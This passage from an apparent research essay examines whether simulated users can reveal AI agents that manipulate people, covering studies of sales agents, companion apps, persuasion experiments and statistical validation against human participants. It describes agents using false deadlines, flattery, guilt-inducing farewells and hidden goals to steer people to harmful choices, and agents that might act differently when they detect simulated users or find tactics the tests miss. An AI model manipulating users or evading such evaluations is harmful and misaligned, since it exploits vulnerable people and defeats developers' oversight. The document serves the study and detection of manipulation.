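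Some evidence suggests that simulated users are reluctant to disengage. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of these customers, 793 paid. At several points in 374 of the conversations, Chen gave a language model the customer's profile and the real conversation so far, and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

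Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The customer was considering the purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked how much it cost. Simulated buyers also considered the purchase too often, in 46.6% of messages compared with 33.7% for real buyers. Chen's conclusion that the simulator reproduced buyers almost exactly refers to an average score.

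The title slightly overstates what the method can show. The method compares pairs of written messages, so it cannot measure how often customers stop replying. The results also come from one service, with a language model as the judge. But they suggest that simulated customers lack the resistance a persuasive agent would meet from real ones. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers' messages showed them considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real customers' messages. A tester using these simulated customers would probably raise false alarms by overestimating the effect of a pitch, and miss what the agent does to people who are trying to leave.

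Adding a goodbye to the script, as De Freitas and colleagues did, solves part of the problem. The tester must also let the simulated user stay or leave after the app replies, and record its choice.

### Where the gaps come from

One likely cause is that most simulators are assistant models playing the part of users. Developers train assistants to be helpful and to keep a conversation moving, whereas real users mumble, stall and lose interest. Kang's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models*, attributes much of the reported failure of simulated users to this choice of model. Chen gives a similar explanation for the missing resistance. The explanation also fits the forum experiment, in which models conceded more readily when an argument was addressed to them than when they watched from outside. It is plausible but not established, because neither Chen nor Chen and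 colleagues compared a model before and after its training as an assistant.

Simulators' excess knowledge may also explain how they differ from people, especially Luna's tendency to correct the user it was playing. Huang tested this by telling Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Luna's objections to endorsements of incorrect opinions fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, still far above the human rate, while its objections to incorrect challenges barely changed. If excess knowledge were the whole explanation, both should have fallen. Luna also declined to reply much more often, so the drop may partly come from following the new instructions rather than from using less knowledge.

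A subtler cause is that a language model given a short persona may simulate a different customer depending on what the agent says. *The Illusion of Intervention* treats this as the same problem as in studies without random assignment, where people who receive a treatment differ from those who do not.

An invented example shows how this can hide manipulation even if every simulated person reacts perfectly. Suppose half of all real customers are trusting and half are wary:

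| | Transfer money after neutral advice | Transfer money after flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting customers | 40% | 60% |
| Wary customers | 10% | 20% |

Flattery then raises the overall rate from 25% to 40%, an effect of 15 points. The simulator reproduces all four percentages correctly, but heavy flattery reads like the start of a story about a scam, so it simulates a wary customer 80% of the time with flattery and 50% without it. The simulated rate with flattery is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%, up from 25%, so the tester measures an effect of 3 points instead of 15.

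Filling in the persona beforehand can prevent this, but the choice of details matters. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, adding general facts such as region, income, education and marital status sometimes made the two simulated populations less alike. Adding answers to questions about the specific topic usually made them more alike, though one model hardly improved in the conversational tests. In the savings example, the tester would have to realise that trust was what varied, then state how trusting each customer is.

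### Why lifelike answers do not reveal the gaps

A developer could check for these problems by comparing simulated people's answers with real ones, but the available real answers usually come from people whom nobody has tried to manipulate. Li and Ji reproduced this situation with their climate experiment. They selected prompts using only the 5,093 participants who had seen no persuasive material, then checked the resulting estimates against the effects on everyone else.

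The prompt with examples from similar people produced the most lifelike answers, but it raised Claude 3 Haiku's average error in estimated effects on climate action from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. A prompt that led the model through a psychological theory of environmental behaviour reduced the error for eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Choosing prompts by realism would have favoured the harmful one and often passed over the useful one. Li and Ji found no consistent link between realism and accurate estimates of effects in two further experiments, with 20,785 participants in total.

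They also found a distortion behind the errors, in which simulated people's actions follow too closely from their beliefs. Among real people, the correlation between belief in climate change and willingness to act on it was only 0.11, compared with 0.39 among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The theory-based prompt raised the simulated correlation to 0.75, even though that prompt had made the estimated effects more accurate.

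Manipulation often exploits the loose connection between people's attitudes and their behaviour. When De Freitas and colleagues read the messages of participants who had kept talking after a manipulative farewell, they found that three quarters had repeated that they were leaving. These participants had stayed without changing their minds about going. A simulator that derives behaviour from attitudes would probably have them close the app. Telling the model to loosen the connection does not reliably correct this. When Li and Ji told the models that behaviour usually changes less and more slowly than attitudes, the error in predicted action fell by about 2 points for one kind of persuasive text and rose by about 8 for another.

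### Repairing the simulator

Better simulators might close these gaps, but simple instructions and examples have a poor record so far. When Chen told simulated customers that they could be uninterested, curt or impatient, the average error almost vanished. Simulated non-buyers became much more realistic, but simulated buyers became too reluctant, so the difference between the two groups' errors barely changed. Huang showed Luna real replies from similar situations, which brought its overall rate of objection closer to the human rate, but its objections still depended just as little on whether the assistant agreed.

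Kang proposes changing the model instead. Before a language model is trained to be an assistant, it has only learned to continue text written by many different people. Kang calls this a human-language mixture model and argues that it is the natural starting point for simulating users. To simulate a particular person, Kang has the model write a long life story and then answer as its narrator. These models predicted what people would say next better than their assistant versions did, and with life stories they reproduced known patterns of political favouritism in games about sharing money and trusting others. The game results are encouraging because they involve choices. But predicting what people say is mostly a matter of level fidelity, and it doesn't show how such a model would respond to an agent that flatters it or begs it to stay.

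*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit psychological model that represents a simulated patient as a network in which, for example, anxiety leads to avoidance, avoidance deepens isolation, and isolation increases anxiety. One language model, the Observer, builds the network from a patient's profile, and another, the Actor, speaks as the patient. During training, the Observer tries to reconstruct the network from the Actor's conversation, and the Actor is trained to favor conversations from which the reconstruction succeeds. The training material comes from 516 psychotherapy case reports.

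Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated their authenticity 4.60 out of 5 on average, the highest of the four simulators they tried, though another simulator stayed in role more consistently. Li and colleagues also used 42 simulated users to test how chatbots respond to people with signs of psychosis. In this test, GPT-4o was the riskiest of three models and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest. Some of the failures resembled those that psychologists had found by playing such users themselves.

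This is more promising for manipulation tests than adding another line to the prompt, because it gives the simulated person an inner process that an agent can influence over time. But the training rewards conversations that match the network, whether or not the network matches a real patient. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and add that safety results depend on the simulator's validity and the range of behaviour it covers. The Observer can add links that the profile does not mention, so the designers need not think of every one. But its training rewards links that another language model rates as plausible, and that model may give a low rating to a human weakness that no one has described.

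Researchers can therefore deliberately fix only the gaps they know about. They can teach a simulator to resist a sales pitch because Chen had records of customers who resisted, and they can include a goodbye in a test because De Freitas and colleagues had noticed how companions respond to goodbyes. Training on broader human data might also close gaps that nobody has named, just as Dezfouli and colleagues' small networks learned habits that nobody had specified. But the developer could not tell which gaps had closed without comparing the simulator's results with results from real people.

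## New strategies and agents more capable than the simulator

Researchers could compare simulators with people on farewells and sales pitches because companion apps and sales agents already used these tactics. An agent might also discover a tactic that nobody has recorded. Whether a simulated customer would react to it depends partly on what makes the tactic new.

### Three senses of "new"

A tactic may be new only to the person who designed the test. Suppose the savings assistant is trying to sell fund A rather than fund B, so it lists a third fund that is slightly worse than A in every way. This third fund, which marketing researchers call a decoy, makes A look better than it did next to B alone. A designer who has never heard of decoys will not plan for one.

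The tactic may also be absent from the simulator's training data. For example, the government might launch a savings bonus after the simulator is trained, and the assistant might falsely tell customers they must transfer their money tonight to get it.

A tactic may also be unknown to anyone. Perhaps customers agree more readily when an assistant's messages get slightly shorter each time, and no salesperson or psychologist has ever noticed. (This example is invented.)

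Each kind of simulator could still react in some of these cases:

| | Scripted | Fitted to choices | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the designer (decoy fund) | No, unless another rule happens to apply | Yes, if the recorded customers chose from lists like this | Probably, since its training text describes decoys |
| Absent from the data (deadline for a new bonus) | Yes, if it has a general rule about deadlines | Only if the case resembles recorded ones | Often, by analogy with other deadlines |
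| Unknown to anyone (shrinking messages) | No | Yes, if the records include message lengths and the pattern | Perhaps, but only from examples |

A simulator can learn a pattern from people's behaviour that nobody has described, as the small networks of Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan did. The hardest tactics to detect are both unknown and missing from the data. For example, an assistant might exploit how people feel about a companion that has remembered every conversation for ten years. No data on that exists, because nobody has had such a companion. A language model would still write a plausible reaction, but it would be a guess.

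Anthis and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested simulations with established measures on well-studied populations, and these tests provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations. They also warn that a model may match human answers through processes quite unlike human ones, and in a new situation those processes could produce answers that differ from people's.

### Why a stronger agent might find more of them

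The worry about capable agents rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A stronger agent predicts people's reactions better.
2. It can search through more strategies.
3. It may have learned from live users, whose reactions reflect weaknesses that the simulator lacks.
4. So more of its effective strategies fall outside what a weaker simulator represents.

All three premises have some supporting evidence. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict the answers that groups of people give, and found that larger models generally did better. Across eight models, *SimBench* scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

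*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on search. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 real conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With two Llama models, this raised the effect on people by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Good data on people can evidently let a small model match a large one that lacks it. The experiment also supports the premise about live users, because the predictor had learned from real people's reactions.

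Wider search brings diminishing returns. If the effects of possible replies follow a bell curve and the predictor is perfect, the best of 12 replies is on average 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical one. The best of 1,000 is 3.2 standard deviations better, so considering about eighty times as many replies only doubles the gain.

The conclusion has much less support. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compares simulated and human users of AI agents, used only GPT-4o as the agent and acknowledges that it therefore cannot assess whether the problems with simulated users vary with the agent's capability.

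The premises also don't settle whether the simulator misses a larger share of a stronger agent's strategies. Suppose a weak agent can find 20 strategies that work on people, and the simulator represents 16 of them. A stronger agent finds 100, and the simulator represents 80. It misses a fifth in both cases. The share grows only if the additional strategies are further from what the simulator represents than the old ones were. But the number of missed strategies also matters to a developer who removes every strategy the test detects, because the weak agent would have 4 effective strategies left and the stronger one would have 20.

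A capable agent may also behave differently if it recognises that its users are simulated.

### AI against champion debaters

Recent AI systems can influence people more than skilled humans do, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants did not know which kind of partner they had. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in a participant's rating minus the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

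| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions using a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI in the same study still led them by 4.1 points.

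The AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Before that, it had written an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in effect, and it predicted persuasion for both the humans and the AI systems.

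Most of the AI's lead in persuasion seems to come from doing more of something that also works for human persuaders, so its greater effect does not show that it found a new weakness. The study also doesn't separate manipulation from good argument. The researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information, and some models were much more accurate than others.

A simulator may still fail to represent a familiar influence. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate the claims, though the experiment limited length and speed together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. A language model playing the listener has no reading speed, so a simulated test could miss any effect of time pressure. People also seemed largely unable to notice false claims. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that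 their partner had lied or made things up. A simulated listener that recognises the false claims might be harder to persuade than a person.

### The levers researchers expected

If designers can predict which kinds of influence matter, they can make sure their simulated people respond to them. The earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues gives some idea of how accurate those predictions would be. It measured how 19 language models affected 76,977 people in the UK across 707 political issues, and varied several things that might make an AI more persuasive.

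Post-training made the most difference, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%, followed by the choice of prompt, which raised it by up to 27%. Model scale and personalization cause much public concern but had smaller effects. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points, and tailoring messages to the individual added about 0.4.

The prompts covered eight strategies, most of them from research on persuasion. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction. Deep canvassing, a method activists use to change minds through long, sympathetic conversations, also did worse.

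A designer who had scripted simulated voters from these theories might well have made them too responsive to personal and moral appeals and not responsive enough to a stream of facts. The researchers did have facts on their list, so a script with a rule for each of the eight strategies would have included the most effective one. But they could not have known beforehand how strong each rule should be.

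The experiment in which a predictor chose the replies is a better test for unlisted channels, because nobody told the predictor which tactics to favour. Its choices added an average of 1.15 claims per conversation. Comparing the eight prompts suggests that each additional claim is worth about 0.30 points, so the claims would explain only

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

of the 2.32-point gain. The rest may come from something nobody has named. It may also come from better-chosen claims, or from each claim having a larger effect when there are few of them, so this is only a hint.

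People's opinions and their behaviour may respond to different influences. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. AI raised the rate of signing petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence of a correlation between its effects on attitudes and on behaviour. A designer who correctly identified what shifts a customer's opinion of a fund could still be wrong about what makes the customer transfer money.

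### Letting the stronger model play the people

One reply to the capability argument is that if a new model predicts people well enough to manipulate them, the developer can also use that model to simulate the customers.

*SimBench* offers a broad test of this reply. Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets on opinions, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other subjects, then asked 45 models to predict how people's answers were distributed. The score compares the model's error with that of a guess that gives every answer an equal share:

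score = 100 × (1 − model's error / equal-shares error)

If 70% of people say yes, a guess of equal shares is off by 20 points. A model that predicts 62% is off by 8 points and scores 60. The benchmark itself divides by the average equal-shares error across a dataset. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models did worse than equal shares.

Scores rose by roughly the same amount each time model size doubled, which supports the reply, but giving models more time to reason did not improve scores. The models also predicted choices less well than opinions. For conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellian attitudes, even the best models often did worse than a guess that gave every answer an equal share.

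Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, improved *SimBench* scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed, but lowered them on questions where people differed most. The decline is a problem for manipulation tests because an agent may harm only a few customers who react differently from everyone else. *SimBench* also uses single questions with no attempt at persuasion, so its scores reflect level fidelity, not effect fidelity.

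Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and newer models may do better. *OdysSim* (2026) tests more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 23 human simulation tasks. Four of its six proprietary models averaged between 53.0 and 65.5, but its tasks and scoring differ from those of *SimBench*, so these figures don't measure how much models have improved since then.

Other comparisons show that a newer or larger model is not always a better simulated user. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* scored six simulators against 351 real sessions. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 came first with 70 out of 100, just ahead of one based on GPT-5 mini with 69. But the GPT-5 mini simulator ranked nine agents more like real users' satisfaction did. Its rank correlation was 0.67, which corresponds to putting 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, compared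 with 0.44, or 26 pairs, for the Claude simulator. The simulators also differed in design, so the model may not explain the difference.

GPT-4.1 scored 50.4, the lowest of twelve models, on the 30 tests in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61.0. The paper suggests that greater capability may make a model worse at simulating the shortcuts people take in security and privacy decisions.

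A developer cannot easily tell from an agent's results which simulator is better. *UserProxyBench* (2026) used the same GPT-5.5 agent and changed only the simulated user, which moved the agent's average reward from 0.644 to 0.796. On telecom tasks, the agent earned the same reward, 0.947, with users played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini. Yet the benchmark's ratings of the simulated users were 0.474 for Sonnet and 0.737 for GPT-4.1 mini.

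Larger language models are not reliably better at simulating human weaknesses. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that do not improve with scale by testing 85 models trained with controlled amounts of computing power and 35 larger ones on surveys, psychology experiments and forecasts of people's lives. Performance improved with scale on most tasks, but the exceptions included matching human biases such as risk aversion and the shortcuts people use when the rewards of different options are related.

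Ziems and colleagues trained two families of models further on records of psychology experiments to see whether the models merely needed more examples. They chose five experiments in which scale had helped least. In four of them, the larger models still did not do significantly better after this training, although they did in two comparison experiments. These models had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and answered multiple-choice questions, so the result may not hold for the largest models. Still, it suggests that a developer should not expect a more capable model to acquire people's weaknesses along with its other abilities.

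### Predicting a weakness without having it

A simulator could succeed without sharing any human weakness if it correctly predicted what people would do. Anthis and colleagues recommend that researchers try asking a model to predict people's behavior as an expert would instead of playing a character, partly because models trained as assistants tend to be too agreeable when they play characters.

*SimBench* also tests this reply, since it asked the instruction-tuned models to state what percentage of people would choose each answer. The score of 40.80 therefore measures how well a model predicts people's answers. Models might predict persuasion better than they predict survey answers, but this modest result gives no reason to assume so.

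The result from the levers study is more encouraging. Its predictor was a language model with no political opinions to change, yet using its predictions to choose replies made chatbots more persuasive to real people. A tester could use a similar model to estimate the agent's effect, and the estimates might even reflect tactics that nobody had named.

The predictor would still have trouble with a much stronger agent. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on conversations with earlier chatbots, and a new agent may say things unlike anything in those conversations, which is another case of covariate shift. When they used the predictor to choose replies for commercial models such as GPT-4.5, the average gain was only 0.6 points. They suggest that these models' drafts may have been too similar for the choice to matter much, but the result doesn't establish how well the predictor would judge unfamiliar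 tactics. Training a predictor to detect manipulation would also require records of real people being manipulated, which simulated tests are meant to avoid.

### One model in both roles

Suppose the same language model plays the savings assistant and its customers, so both roles draw on the same training text. If that text contains no trace of a human weakness, the simulated customers will not show it, but the assistant will also lack the information to exploit it deliberately. The shared gap may then do little harm.

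The danger grows when the assistant gains an ability that the simulated customers lack, for instance because the developer trains it further on live users' ratings and leaves the customers on the original model. A mismatch can occur even when the same model plays both roles, if its training has made it hard to fool. The model can then use a sales trick described in its training text when it plays the assistant, yet it resists the trick when it plays the customer.

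Using the same model in both roles also removes a possible check, since a different model might react where the first does not. The benefit of switching may be limited, however, because different models often make the same mistakes. Models agreed with one another more than with people about which arguments on the forum r/ChangeMyView were convincing. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six models from four families answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. Errors presumably overlap even more when one model fills both roles, though Zerhoudi did not test this.

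About two thirds of the common error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared one country with another. In a manipulation test that compares two agents, errors that are the same with both agents also cancel. The error from leaving out a human weakness does not cancel, even if every model shares it, because it arises only with the agent that exploits that weakness.

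## What periodic tests on people can and cannot show

Tests on people can reveal weaknesses that comparing models with one another cannot, such as a weakness that every model leaves out. Participants have their weaknesses whether or not anyone has described them. Human validation uses such tests to check whether a simulator's results hold for real people.

### The procedure

When testing the savings assistant on people, the developer needs to try both the strategies that the simulated test flagged and strategies that didn't sway the simulated customers. Trying only the flagged strategies can reveal the simulated test's false alarms but not the manipulation it missed. The developer also needs at least one condition in which the assistant has the goal of selling the fund and picks its own tactics, so that it can react to things that real customers mention and simulated ones don't.

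The developer then recruits consenting participants, assigns each at random to the neutral agent or one of the strategies, and asks the same question before and after the conversation. A simulated counterpart of each participant, with the same starting belief and profile, goes through the same condition. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Strategy | Effect on participants | Effect in the simulator |
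|---|---|---|
| Remarks about other customers | 6 points | 5 points |
| False deadline | 8 points | 6 points |
| Flattery | 4 points | 3 points |
| Mentions of a late husband | 9 points | 0 points |

If the developer decided beforehand to tolerate a gap of 2 points, the simulator passes on three strategies and fails on the fourth. The developer can try to repair it, but must check the repaired version on new participants, since a simulator adjusted to fit one set of results will match that set whether or not it has improved. Or the developer can reject the simulator for this kind of tactic and test on people instead. Either way, the developer needs to repeat the comparison when the agent or the simulator changes.

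### Repairing the simulator or calibrating its results

*This human study did not involve human subjects* describes two ways to use such a comparison. In the heuristic approach, researchers adjust the simulator's prompt, training or settings until its results resemble the human ones, then use it in place of people in related situations. The resemblance may not carry over to those situations. In the replication by Cui and colleagues, language models reproduced many of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model.

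Highly accurate predictions of individual answers don't guarantee an accurate estimate either. The paper cites a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which predictions that were 90% accurate still produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when a simulator errs in different directions with the goal-driven agent and the neutral agent.

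Statistical calibration leaves the simulator as it is and uses the human sample to correct for its errors. In one version, called prediction-powered inference, the corrected effect is

human effect − λ × (simulated effect for the same participants − simulated effect for a larger simulated sample)

Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ = 0 means ignoring the simulator. Suppose a strategy moves 300 participants by 11 points, their simulated counterparts by 5, and a larger sample of 10,000 simulated customers by 6. With λ = 1, the corrected effect is 11 − (5 − 6) = 12 points. The simulator underestimates the effect by about 6 points, but this error is in both simulated figures and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining one-point difference is a hint that these 300 people happened to be slightly harder to influence than the population they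 came from.

The method requires the larger simulated sample to represent people from the same population as the participants, in the same experimental conditions. The model must not have learned from the participants' answers, and there must be enough participants to estimate the simulator's errors reliably. The guarantee applies to large samples, so any single study can still be inaccurate.

So far, calibration has only slightly reduced the number of participants needed. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and the result was as precise as a study with at most 11,275 people. Calibration will probably not replace most of the participants.

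### Why old strategies do not cover a new one

Calibration works even when a simulator does not represent a channel, if people have been exposed to the strategy. For the mentions of the late husband, both simulated effects would be zero, so the corrected effect would equal the human effect of 9 points, which is right but comes entirely from the participants.

Now suppose the assistant learns to vary its reply times, and that this would move real customers by 12 points and simulated ones by 0. No participant has met this tactic, so the developer has only the errors on earlier strategies to go by. Across the four strategies in the table, the human effects average 6.75 points and the simulated effects 3.5. Adding the difference to the simulated effect of the new tactic gives

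0 + (6.75 − 3.5) = 3.25 points

which is still below the 5-point threshold for reporting manipulation. Multiplying by the ratio of the two averages is worse, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

Errors on old strategies predict errors on new ones only if both come from the same distribution. Researchers can ensure this by sampling at random from a fixed list. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes an approach by Manning and Horton in which researchers define every variation of a task that interests them and test a random sample. A developer could list several hundred manipulative strategies and draw some at random for human testing. If the simulator was right about all 59 strategies in a random sample, the developer could be 95% confident that it was right about at least 95% of the list, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That would take 59 human experiments,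 and the result would not apply to strategies missing from the list.

An agent's strategies are also not a random sample. Once a developer has trained away every strategy the simulated test detects, only those it misses remain, so the simulator's record on earlier strategies will be better than its performance on the remaining ones.

### Two experiments on people

In one large test on people, Akbulut and colleagues evaluated Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. In the finance studies, participants believed they were trying out an investment platform. They said how they would divide a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a steady fund and a riskier one. They then either talked to the model for at least five turns or read cards that favoured one of the funds.

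After giving their final answer, participants could ask to speak to a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. In the policy studies, they could instead sign a petition and make a donation, and in the health studies, they could get advice about a food supplement and a cheap trial of it. The stakes were low, but these choices are closer to real behaviour than a rating on a scale.

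The model influenced people most in finance, less in public policy and least in health. In health, the version with only a covert goal was even less likely than the cards to make people more confident in a view they already held. The cards may explain part of the difference between topics, because those in the health studies contained invented reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive. Results also varied by country, with 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US showing a significant difference. So a simulator that matches British savers may be wrong about Indian savers or British patients.

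In this evaluation, counting manipulative tactics was a poor substitute for measuring their effects. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on a person's surroundings were associated with more. No tactic was significantly associated with what participants did. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear when participants were already resisting. Still, a developer who chose strategies for human testing by counting tactics in transcripts could easily pick the wrong ones.

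Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested far fewer people (233), but their control group also talked to an AI. Each participant considered three everyday situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation came with four options, one good and three harmful in different ways. Participants rated the options, talked to the AI for at least ten turns and rated them again.

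All the agents ran on GPT-4o and knew the participant's personality scores. The neutral agent had instructions to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good one. A strategy-enhanced agent had the same scoring system and a list of established manipulation techniques. The table gives the share of decisions in which participants switched to a harmful option:

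| | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative agent | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Strategy-enhanced agent | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two agents on purchases, which does not change the overall picture.)

The list of techniques did not raise these rates, so a hidden goal was enough in this study, as in much of the DeepMind evaluation. This is a good reason to include a condition in which the agent chooses its own tactics. The neutral agent's figures also matter, because over a quarter of purchase decisions went wrong even with an agent that was trying to help. Without that baseline, a tester might have attributed all of the 61.4% to manipulation.

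The participants were also poor at noticing the manipulation. Among those who discussed purchases with the manipulative agent, 86.8% found it helpful and only 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, though the researchers did not ask about motives directly. But participants were judging options for an imagined user, and people might be more careful, or more emotional, when their own money or friendships are at stake.

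Both experiments provide the human data needed to validate a simulated population, but a developer would still need to put simulated counterparts through the same conversations and compare the effects.

### What a single session leaves out

Some influence takes longer than one conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied it in a four-week randomised trial, separate from the study that compared people with simulated twins. The researchers altered the internal activity of a Llama model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. The 2,028 UK adults in the trial talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month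 later.

In the first session of the long trial, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

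After four weeks, people who had talked to a warm version were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points. After a single session, the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. At the end of each trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. In the long trial 44% did so, and the odds were twice as high as after a single session. The model's warmth affected how many people said goodbye in the long trial but not in the single-session trial.

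A single-session test would therefore have overestimated how much people would go on enjoying a warm chatbot and missed their growing wish for more of it. This comparison between trials is limited because Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned versions within each trial but did not randomly assign people to the trials. A warm manner is not necessarily manipulative, but it becomes a concern when it makes people want something that does them no good. The evidence for that here is mixed. Four weeks with a warm version neither improved nor worsened people's emotional or social health. However, 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the researchers estimate that the warm versions produced one additional such case for every 23 people.

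Other studies are less alarming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises a three-week study in which people's social attraction to a chatbot fell, and a five-week study in which active users became more attached but not more dependent. Daily use does not reliably create dependence, so a developer has to test each chatbot.

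The choice of comparison also matters. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for 28 days, and those who used it longer each day ended up more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to exceed the five-minute minimum, so people prone to dependence may have talked for longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how these people would have fared without one.

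Another difficulty with extending a study from weeks to a year is that people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and only 439 of them completed the second survey (2026) about a year later. If people whom the chatbot has harmed are less likely to return, the remaining sample will look healthier than the original one. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but any correction depends on assumptions about the people who left.

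### Finding a weakness in one person out of fifty

A participant's weakness can only show up in the results if the study includes somebody who has it. Suppose that 2% of people are vulnerable to a strategy, the smallest share that Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target among its simulated users. The numbers in the rest of this example are illustrative. The chance that a sample of *n* people contains at least one vulnerable person is

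1 − 0.98ⁿ

which reaches 95% at 149 people.

Including one vulnerable person in a test is not nearly enough to detect the effect. Suppose everyone makes a harmful choice 10% of the time with the neutral agent, and the strategy raises this to 50% only in the 2% of people who are vulnerable. The average rises by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 percentage points, from 10% to 10.8%. Among 149 people, that is about one harmful choice beyond the 15 expected with the neutral agent, and the tester cannot tell which one the strategy caused.

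To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% two-sided test, each arm of the experiment needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.108 × 0.892) / 0.008² ≈ 23,000 people

The DeepMind evaluation had about 1,100 people per arm for each subject across the three countries combined. By the same formula, that is enough to detect a rise from 10% to about 14%, which is five times the rise in this example.

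Recruiting people who are likely to be vulnerable reduces the numbers dramatically:

| Share of participants who are vulnerable | Harmful choices with the manipulative agent | People needed per arm | People the agent pushes into a harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.8% | 23,000 | 183 |
| 10% | 14% | 1,030 | 41 |
| 20% | 18% | 290 | 23 |
| 50% | 30% | 59 | 12 |

The targeted study is much better in that it harms far fewer people, but it is ethically worse in another respect. The risk to each participant rises from 0.8% to 20%, and the researchers have sought out these people because they are easy to harm. Their consent may also be less trustworthy if the weakness that makes them vulnerable to the agent also makes them inclined to agree to the study.

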